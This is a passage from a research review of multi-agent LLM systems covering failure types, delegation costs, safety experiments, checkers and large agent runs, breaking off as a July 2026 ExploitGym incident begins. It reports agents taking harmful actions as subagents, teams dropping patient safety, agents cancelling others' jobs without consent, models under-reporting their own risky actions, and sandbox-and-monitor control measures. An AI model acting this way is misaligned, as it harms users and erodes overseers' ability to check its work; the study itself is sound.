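*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, supplies the classification that most later work uses. An early version, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes, had experts annotate runs of five systems on 150 tasks. The dataset later grew to 1,642 runs from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types and three groups:

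- **System design:** the system gives agents poor tasks or roles, or agents ignore the ones they have.
- **Misalignment between agents:** agents withhold information, misread each other or work at cross purposes.
- **Verification:** the system stops too early or accepts a result that nobody has checked properly.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. Each agent did roughly what its role required, so testing them one at a time might not have revealed either problem.

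Some early failures had little to do with cooperation. *MASLab* (2025) examined the AgentVerse system running on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the failures came from wrongly formatted output, which stopped the system from producing any answer. That finding largely no longer applies to newer models. When Yuan and colleagues sorted the weak runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the three recurring problems were not formatting errors but misunderstanding the task, stopping too early and deadlock.

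The problem of agents stopping early has partly improved. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish prematurely as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. The company cites this as a workaround that can become outdated as models improve. But Yuan and colleagues still saw single agents stop early on long research and everyday tasks, which is a reason to give parts of those tasks to subagents.

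Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models would not be enough, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this conclusion to argue for redundancy and voting. The 2026 experiments support the conclusion for tightly connected tasks, where three splitting methods did worse than a single agent even with much better models. On other tasks, better models have made delegation practical where it used to fail, as one of delegation's best-known critics found.

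### Cognition's case for a single writer

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (June 2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that agents working in parallel produce fragile results. In his example, subagents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its instructions and makes a background like that of Super Mario Bros., while another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine them.

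Yan argued that copying the user's request to both subagents wouldn't solve this, because in practice much of the relevant information is in earlier conversation and tool results. He recommended that agents share their full histories. Even then, the bird and the background might clash in style, since neither subagent can see what the other is doing. Every action involves small unwritten decisions, and parallel agents make them differently. In Yuan and colleagues' terms, the two halves of the game have too many connections to separate cleanly. Yan therefore defaulted to one agent working in sequence, with a separate model to compress its history on very long jobs.

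Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that some designs now worked. He attributed this to models becoming better at using tools and at summarising what a collaborator needs to know. He still thought swarms of agents writing in parallel saw little use. In the designs that worked, one agent usually made all the changes while others advised or reviewed.

Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. It works best when it has not seen the coding agent's context. According to Yan, this is because a long history makes a model's decisions worse, and because a reviewer that starts from the code can question things the coding agent took for granted, including a bad instruction from the user. For reviewing, this reverses his earlier advice to share as much context as possible. Devin then decides which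 reported bugs to fix, using its fuller context about what the user wants.

Devin can also act as a manager that divides a large job among other Devins. At first, managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and acted as if their subagents could see what they saw. Subagents didn't pass on discoveries that other subagents needed. Yan attributes some of this to training, which had rarely put models in settings where such messages mattered.

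These reports come from a company that sells the product, and they include no comparison with a single agent on the same budget. But like the controlled experiments, they indicate that work is hard to divide when many small decisions have to fit together. Gathering information and reviewing finished code require fewer such decisions.

### Cheaper subagents under a strong orchestrator

Splitting a task can also save money if most of the work goes to a cheaper model. On BrowseComp, Anthropic reported that a Claude Fable 5 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 5 subagents reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, from a company that sells add-ons for coding agents, gives the underlying figures: 86.8% correct at $18.53 a problem for the mixed team, and 90.8% at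 $40.56 for Fable 5. Each extra correct answer from using Fable 5 throughout therefore cost

($40.56 − $18.53) / (0.908 − 0.868) ≈ $551.

Most users would take the cheaper team at that price, though someone who badly needs one particular answer might not.

It is less clear what these figures show about dividing labour. The Decoder presents the baseline simply as Fable 5's performance, but Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics* describes it as an all-Fable 5 team. If Arize is right, both systems divided the work in the same way and the whole saving came from cheaper subagents.

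*Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, compares a team of agents with a single agent. Each had to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States and verify all twenty facts on official pages. In the team, a Fable 5 orchestrator with no tools of its own sent Sonnet 5 subagents to read the web. The single agent, also Fable 5, had the same web tools as the subagents and was told to confirm every fact from two sources. The two systems read about the same amount, but the team was roughly 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster.

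The team was faster because its agents worked in parallel. It was cheaper mainly because input tokens cost $2 per million with Sonnet 5 and $10 with Fable 5. Sonnet's price was introductory and due to rise to $3 after August 2026. If the single agent's bill were $10 and the team's $4, nearly all of it for Sonnet, the increase would raise the team's bill to about $6. The single agent would then cost 1.7 times as much as the team, down from 2.5 times.

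The single agent checked fewer sources and cost less than the team when left to its own judgement, so the team saves money only for users who want the stricter checking. Both systems listed the parks from memory and wrongly included Kings Canyon instead of Great Smoky Mountains. The subagents verified the facts they received, but nobody had asked them to verify the list.

Delegation has to involve enough reading to cover its own cost. In Claude Fast's example, the orchestrator writes 2,000 tokens of instructions and the subagent returns a report of 2,000. At the introductory prices, writing and reading both messages costs

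$0.100 + $0.004 + $0.020 + $0.020 = $0.144.

Each million tokens that Sonnet reads in place of Fable saves $8, so the subagent has to read at least

0.144 / 8 = 0.018 million,

or 18,000 tokens, before delegation pays. The real threshold is higher, because each subagent also needs its own standing instructions and may read pages that another has already read. Claude Fast reports that Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, found the limit in practice. On an easier set of BrowseComp problems, which needed about 0.37 million tokens of reading each instead of 31 million, mixing the models cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone and did no better.

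Kim and colleagues also found evidence against always putting the strongest model in charge. In their preliminary tests on web research, which used older models, orchestrated systems did better with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents than with the reverse. This makes sense when the hard part is judging what a page means. Abrams similarly warns that a cheap model may leave the details that mattered out of its summary of what it read.

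Developers can also reverse the roles, as Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes, so that a cheaper model does all the work and calls a stronger one for guidance when it gets stuck. Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as adviser reached about 92% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, at 63% of the cost, and it called Fable about once per task. This arrangement suits connected work better because one agent keeps the whole history. But the cheaper model has to recognise when it needs help. Cognition's SWE-1.5 model wasn't good enough at this, and Yan says its successor is better but still falls short.

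### What the economic pressure favours

Some reasons for splitting a task are likely to last longer than others. If a team wins by using more tokens, a single agent may be able to use them too, and Kimi K2.5 working alone nearly matched Moonshot's swarm once the harness managed its context. Savings from cheaper subagents depend on a price gap that a company can change at any time. SAIGE's gain on everyday work has a firmer basis because it came with almost no extra reading, though it would shrink if models became better at handling long histories.

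For now, the price gap matters. Drew Breunig, whom Willison quoted in August 2026, wrote that elaborate harnesses had seemed a waste of effort while each new model was better at the same price or less. Fable 5 cost so much that developers began to think about which work to send to which model. But Anthropic's *Claude models explained* notes that a stronger model often costs less per task, because it needs fewer turns to get it right. Merging two steps can also remove errors at the boundary between them. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread the description, and by 2025, according to Yan, a single model more often did both.

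The pressure therefore favours splitting reading-heavy work among several agents when its parts have few connections, and keeping tightly connected work with one agent, perhaps with a reviewer or adviser. This partly supports Drexler's expectation that complex work would be divided, but gives much less support to his expectation that specialists would do the parts. Anthropic says its classes of model differ mainly in how hard a problem they can handle, and at what price and speed, and don't specialise in kinds of work.

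The mix also tends to leave decisions to one agent. In Abrams's design, the orchestrator plans the research and writes the answer, and in most of Cognition's designs one agent makes all the changes. Both are closer to a single agent with elaborate tools than to a market of services. Cognition has found one partial exception, in which it runs Claude and GPT models together and sends each part of the work to whichever model does it best. Some models are better at debugging and others at writing tests or interpreting images, so developers have a reason to combine separately trained models even at the same price.

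## Experiments on whether delegated work stays safe and checkable

Cognition found that its reviewing agent did better when it couldn't see the coding agent's history. But seeing less can also be dangerous, because an agent can only refuse a harmful job if it can tell what the job is. Limiting what subagents see, which makes them efficient, therefore affects two of the six tests, those for readable interfaces and independent checks. Since 2025, researchers have measured both in controlled experiments.

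### What a subagent loses when it sees only its part

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer, using 300 hand-written tasks. The user's request was always innocent, but harm could come from something the agent met along the way, such as a fraudulent website, or from the result of the work. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet took a harmful action in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. As a subagent under a GPT-5 orchestrator, it did so on 92.7%. A team with Claude in both roles reached about 91%, so GPT-5 doesn't explain the rise. Some of the rise may come from extra steps, since the team could take up to 25 and the lone agent only 15.

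To find the cause, the researchers took 43 tasks that Claude alone had consistently refused at the first step and the team of agents had never refused. When they reran Claude alone on these tasks, it caused harm on 12. When they replaced the user's request with the orchestrator's complete list of subtasks, it caused harm on 34. They then asked Claude to guess the original request from the list and the opening screen, and when they used its guess as the instruction, it caused harm on 37.

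The researchers picked these 43 tasks because the two arrangements behaved so differently on them, so the effect on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. But Claude saw all the subtasks in order and still couldn't work out what had made it refuse, so each subagent's narrow view was only part of the problem. The orchestrator's written instructions had left out the purpose of the job, and a supervisor reading them wouldn't find it there either.

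The size of the subtasks also mattered. In another experiment with 80 tasks, Ding and colleagues allowed 20 screen actions per task and varied how many of those actions the orchestrator could hand over at once.

| Actions per subtask | Rounds of delegation | Tasks the orchestrator blocked | Tasks the subagent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

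When the orchestrator hands over a whole job, it has to write down what the job will achieve, which can trigger its safety training. An instruction for only two actions describes a click or a line of typing that would look the same in a harmless job. With larger subtasks, the orchestrator also sometimes rewrote the plan to make it safe or stopped before an irreversible step.

Most of the increase came at the last setting, where the orchestrator no longer divided anything, and even there it let 65 of the 80 tasks through. The direction of the result matters more than the exact numbers, because all 80 tasks had gone wrong in at least one earlier run and the models are now more than a year old.

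This result is awkward for Drexler's model, which treats withholding information from a component as a means of control. A subagent that may only click twice has a tightly bounded task, but neither it nor a supervisor can tell from the instruction what the task is for, and the subagent needed that information in order to refuse.

### When safety is nobody's module

Even agents that understand the whole job may leave its safety to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, running each about 30 times in each arrangement.

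One assignment was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

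The agents therefore couldn't meet both goals, and the teams compromised more on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two.

The second assignment was a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. Nobody could have predicted the team's result on one assignment by testing the model alone or by testing the team only on the other assignment.

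The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Claude had to support each "yes" with a quotation. Teams did these things less often than single agents. At least one agent noticed the harm in only 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task.

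Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 3.9 points, so these behaviours accounted for

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

of the gap. This is an association, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but could not assign the behaviours. On the recommender, the same analysis accounted for 16% of the gap and the result wasn't statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but leaves most of the recommender result unexplained.

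The researchers tried several obvious remedies, but none reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. They added a reviewer for each coder, had the coders review each other, and had the manager review everyone. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. They also tried telling each coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

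Two other changes did better. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
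| Team with a safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead helped on the sepsis task by getting someone to test the whole program and fix it. The specification didn't increase testing, so it probably made the coders more cautious within their own modules. Combining the lead and the specification was the most reliable remedy, although Opus 4.6 teams still trailed the single agent by 8 points on the recommender. In a third experiment, on writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team removed the gap for Opus 4.1.

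All the models were Anthropic's, and earlier work had already found gaps on these tasks, so the gaps can't be assumed to be typical of agent teams. In this experiment, tests of the parts failed to predict the whole because the agents were too separate and none was responsible for the whole. The best remedy was to give one agent that responsibility. This result complicates one of the interventions proposed earlier for telling separate services from a single agent, under which such a failure would suggest a single agent.

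### One agent per user

Unlike Srinivasan's nine agents, which had a common assignment, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each worked for a different person and had to share something, such as a calendar or a budget. The paper compared these groups with a single agent that served everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs per arrangement, and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The groups resemble Drexler's services with separate clients more than they resemble an orchestrator's subagents.

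In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the greatest possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. In larger groups, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether users had consented, and its judgements weren't checked against human ones.

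In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 92.8% of the time and a single agent 96.8%. When the same kind of facts arrived over several calls, separate agents succeeded 56.9% of the time and the single agent 92.6%. Two other models also had a much smaller gap when each agent had complete information. Even with complete information, separate Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max agents had success rates 12 and 10 points below the single agent's.

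Better instructions could make up for dividing the work among separate agents. Telling separate Opus 5 agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on facts from other callers, and to book before ending the call raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent had reached 84.3% under the original instructions. Adding a lead agent also improved the use of the computing budget. But when the agents belong to strangers, there may be nobody who can write common rules or appoint a lead.

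A lead agent can also be hidden from the other agents. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 simulations of five-agent groups, some with a coordinator whose edits reached the others as system updates. These groups scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader on an index of "dissociation". Every group, however, found at least one of three errors planted in a software specification. The study is weak evidence either way. Apart from a small pilot with Llama, it used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Fukui registered it after collecting part of the data. The index relies on counts of keywords and private remarks, and goes up when agents use fewer sexual words. Every group passed the specification task, so it couldn't show whether hidden coordination made the work worse.

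### Shared mistakes

Drexler counted similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier, but similar agents can also fail together without colluding at all.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of benchmarks and 71 on another. Models often chose the same wrong answer, particularly if they shared a developer or architecture. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so they may not be better at checking one another's work.

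Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between people's errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from other research on different questions.

A correlation of 0.77 removes most of the benefit of asking several models. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

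n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

Agreement between models isn't much safer to rely on when the models are highly confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong, and models from the two companies tended to be confident in the mistakes they shared. The sample was too small to establish how much of this was chance.

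Copies may also cause trouble by acting alike, even if no single choice is wrong. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine agents choose between two services with limited room. With two of the models, groups did much better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. An orchestrator could vary its subagents' inputs with almost no extra work, but this would not give them knowledge they all lack.

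### Models that prefer their own work

Checkers may also be too generous to work that resembles their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and all eight favoured their own. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how agents handled customer complaints. Each favoured agents from its own family, though GPT-5's preference was much weaker than the others'.

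*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models judging coding and health tasks favoured their own work even when they had to mark specific points against detailed criteria. The bias was stronger when a judge recognised the work as its own.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four sets of coding and tool-use actions and found that they more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when judging them in the conversation that had produced them than in a new one. Merely telling a model that an action was its own did not have this effect. A subagent that starts with an empty context window should therefore judge the orchestrator's work more strictly than the orchestrator would, even if both run on the same model.

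### Checkers from the same family and from others

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared these options across 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker would help if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. In an invented case, a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

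54 / (54 + 20) ≈ 73%,

so the checker adds 13 points to the original 60%. If it accepted only 10 wrong answers, it would add 24.

Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. The more a checker's own answers resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them better at checking answers from other families but worse at checking their own. The experiments used short problems with definite answers and models of at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to long agent runs.

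Using a checker from a different model family isn't enough if the checker is weak. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and wrote the final version. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all the tests.

| Writer | No review | Review by the same model | Review by the other model |
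|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 84.5 | 89.7 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it corrected 3 and broke 13. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it improved them a lot, but the pair still did slightly worse than Claude alone and cost nearly twice as much. For this kind of work, a developer would do better to have the stronger model write the program without a review.

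Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, asked whether two reviewers find different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors between them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 and missed 65. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also couldn't verify the records of the Claude reviews and didn't check the automatic scoring by hand.

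### Checks from outside

Most of these experiments tested reviewers on short, separate pieces of work, but an orchestrator's mistakes can build on each other. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this with 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, working on the code left by the earlier requests. On average, the ten models tested completed 51% of the chains. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

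The researchers then tested whether a reviewing agent could prevent this. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model reliably checked its own work or another model's. The test was hard because the agents that wrote the wrong code had already declared it finished.

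Reviewers look better in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), where the top five comments from Claude Opus 5 on each proposed change covered 71.9% of known bugs. But that figure doesn't count false alarms. A reviewer that raises five complaints about every change may help a programmer who can judge them, but an orchestrator can't use it to decide which changes to accept. Performance also dropped by as much as 25.5% on a company's internal code.

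A simple message from outside helped more reliably. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. When the repair worked, the next request failed no more often than it would have if the code had been right from the start. Even when the messages wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, completion fell by at most 2 points.

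The verdicts behind those messages came from tests that human developers had written and the agents couldn't see. In an orchestrated system, too, the most independent checker is often a person or a tool, because the agents tend to share a model. Systems that rely on copies of one model to check each other therefore mostly lack independent checks. An equally strong model from another family is a partial improvement, but tests that somebody else wrote are better where they exist.

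### Logs that exist, make sense and reach someone in time

The experiments separate three aspects of readable interfaces that are easy to confuse. The easiest to achieve is having a log, since harnesses already keep one. Most of the findings about teams depend on such records. Systems that communicate in plain language meet this narrow standard.

Understanding the log is harder. In the desktop experiment, the orchestrator's instructions were easy to read, but Claude couldn't work out the purpose of the job from them. People might do better, though none of these studies tested people on the logs of an agent team. The sepsis teams' most important failure was that nobody ran the finished program on real data. A log has no entry for a step that nobody took, so a reader has to know what should have happened to notice that it's missing.

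Srinivasan and colleagues also gave the model that read those transcripts an advantage by telling it at the start how many sepsis cases the program had missed. A supervisor watching a run in progress doesn't yet know whether it will go wrong, or which of nine transcripts to open.

Even a clear log is of limited use if nobody reads it before the agents act. In the experiment with chains of software requests, a reader who found the first mistake at the end of the chain might have had to repair everything built on it. Paliskara and colleagues measured the delay between agents among personal assistants that placed a group order or made a booking. In each scenario, one user had a specific request. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of runs, but had it in context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. When the request was not in context, the order was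 much less likely to meet it.

The researchers reran the failed cases with and without a software rule that blocked the order while the agent had unread messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of cases with the rule and 45.5% without it. A harness could apply the same rule to people by blocking irreversible actions until a supervisor has opened the relevant part of the log. That would lose some of the speed of parallel agents, and the supervisor might open the log without acting on it. In the clinic, when facts arrived over several calls, the responsible Opus 5 agent failed to book some patients in time, and for 57% of those patients it had all the facts by its last action.

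## What large multi-agent runs have done in practice

Those safety experiments used small teams of agents, and researchers often picked tasks that would expose a particular weakness. During 2026, AI companies ran dozens, hundreds or thousands of agents on a single project for days at a time. These runs were not controlled experiments, so they are weaker evidence about causes, but they show what agents do on long jobs. To compare them, it helps to know who set the goal, what limited the work, what the agents could pass to one another, and who or what checked the result.

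### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. Both of these runs used Lean, which comes with its own checking program.

Anthropic published the first complete formal proof in September 2026. Its researcher Tianyi Peng set the goal, and dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof over 11 days. Peng's mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem soon. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

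The project recovered when the agents switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built. DAPLab (2026), their laboratory at Columbia University, describes the platform's core as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Formal mathematics is unusually easy to divide because an agent that uses another agent's theorem needs only the theorem's statement, not its proof. The statement works much like the bridge edges where Yuan and colleagues cut their tasks.

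*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run at Anthropic with one lead agent and 999 helpers. This team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct it. It finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The comparison favors the second team, however, because that team started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), which already contained much of the planning. It also started with the definitions it needed, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved.

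Anthropic told the lead agent to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helper agents to expect work from the lead. The agents could share files through a common code repository and write to a common database. They could decide how to organise themselves. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the sequence of events.

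| Stage | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | The lead set up database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. |
| First assignments | The lead gave the statements to groups of 16 or 17 helpers. |
| After about 27 minutes | The helpers had proved three statements. The lead shelved 47 that they thought too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten. |
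| Next stage | The team proved those ten in about 70 minutes and went back to the harder ones. |
| Later | Helpers created their own subtasks and claimed them without waiting for the lead. |
| Near the end | About 750 helpers worked on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof relies. They split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. |
| 28.4 hours | They proved Langlands–Tunnell, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later. |

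One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing the Langlands–Tunnell part at less than 1%. The table also shows that the team started as an orchestrator with subagents and during the run became more like an agent team, in which members find their own work.

Anthropic ran each agent in a sandbox with no internet access, connected only to a gateway to the model, the repository and the database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. These safety measures were unrelated to the mathematics. Martin says they overlap because no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

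### What a proof checker settles

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps under fixed rules. It makes no difference whether the agent that wrote the step was confused, careless or dishonest, because an invalid step fails in every case. Someone who wants to trust the Fermat proof therefore has only two main things to check. The proof must establish the intended statement, and it must not smuggle in extra assumptions. Anthropic reports that the first proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a comparison program matched its statement to the one in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. The statement is short. The proof has 13 million lines, and a person who read one line per second without sleeping would need

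13,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 150 days.

Lean checks only the finished proof, though. It would accept the same proof from agents that had broken out of their sandboxes to get more computing power, so the classifier and the monitor were still necessary. People may also learn little from a correct proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

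Most work has no such checker because nobody can write down exactly what counts as success. A program can test whether a game loads, for example, but a person has to play it to judge whether it is fun. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build an open-world fantasy game people could play in a browser. The games were all bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human could follow. Some groups had prescribed roles and others had a "CEO" that handed out assignments, but neither made much difference.

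### Tests in place of an orchestrator

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project to write a program that translates C code into machine instructions and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Sixteen agents worked on it for two weeks and wrote 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of just under $20,000.

The team had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software made the second agent choose again. The agents otherwise communicated only through the shared code and the notes they left in it. They used the failing tests to see what still needed doing, so Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He also gave a few agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

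This broke down when the agents reached the kernel, which was effectively one huge test. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini's solution was to have GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and leave only the rest to the new compiler. Suppose, as an invented example, that the new compiler mishandles 5 files out of 1,000. If it builds the whole kernel, every attempt fails at the same place. If it builds a random tenth, the chance of missing all five bad files is about

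0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so roughly four builds in ten fail, and they usually fail because of different files. The agents can then work on separate bugs again. A person had to see why the agents were stuck and redesign the task for them.

Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. For one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, it called GCC. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, that compares the compiler to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Carlini was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified, since it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

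Hidden tests make a better check. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how the company behind the Cursor code editor had a team of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Planner agents divided the work and worker agents wrote the code. The company then tested the result with millions of queries with known answers, a test suite the agents didn't know existed. Every configuration of the new system passed all of it.

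That was possible because SQLite already existed and people knew the right answers. A team that builds something new can't rely on such a suite. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, more than 1,000 agents produced a prototype operating system over eight days. The prototype boots, which a machine can confirm in seconds, but a system that boots could still have serious security flaws.

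### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, a much larger set of agents did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, to investigate. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

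On July 7 and over the next few days, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other approach, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs couldn't be broken that way. The agents had no orchestrator and worked in parallel, each with its own task and sandbox. OpenAI meant to keep them fully isolated from one another.

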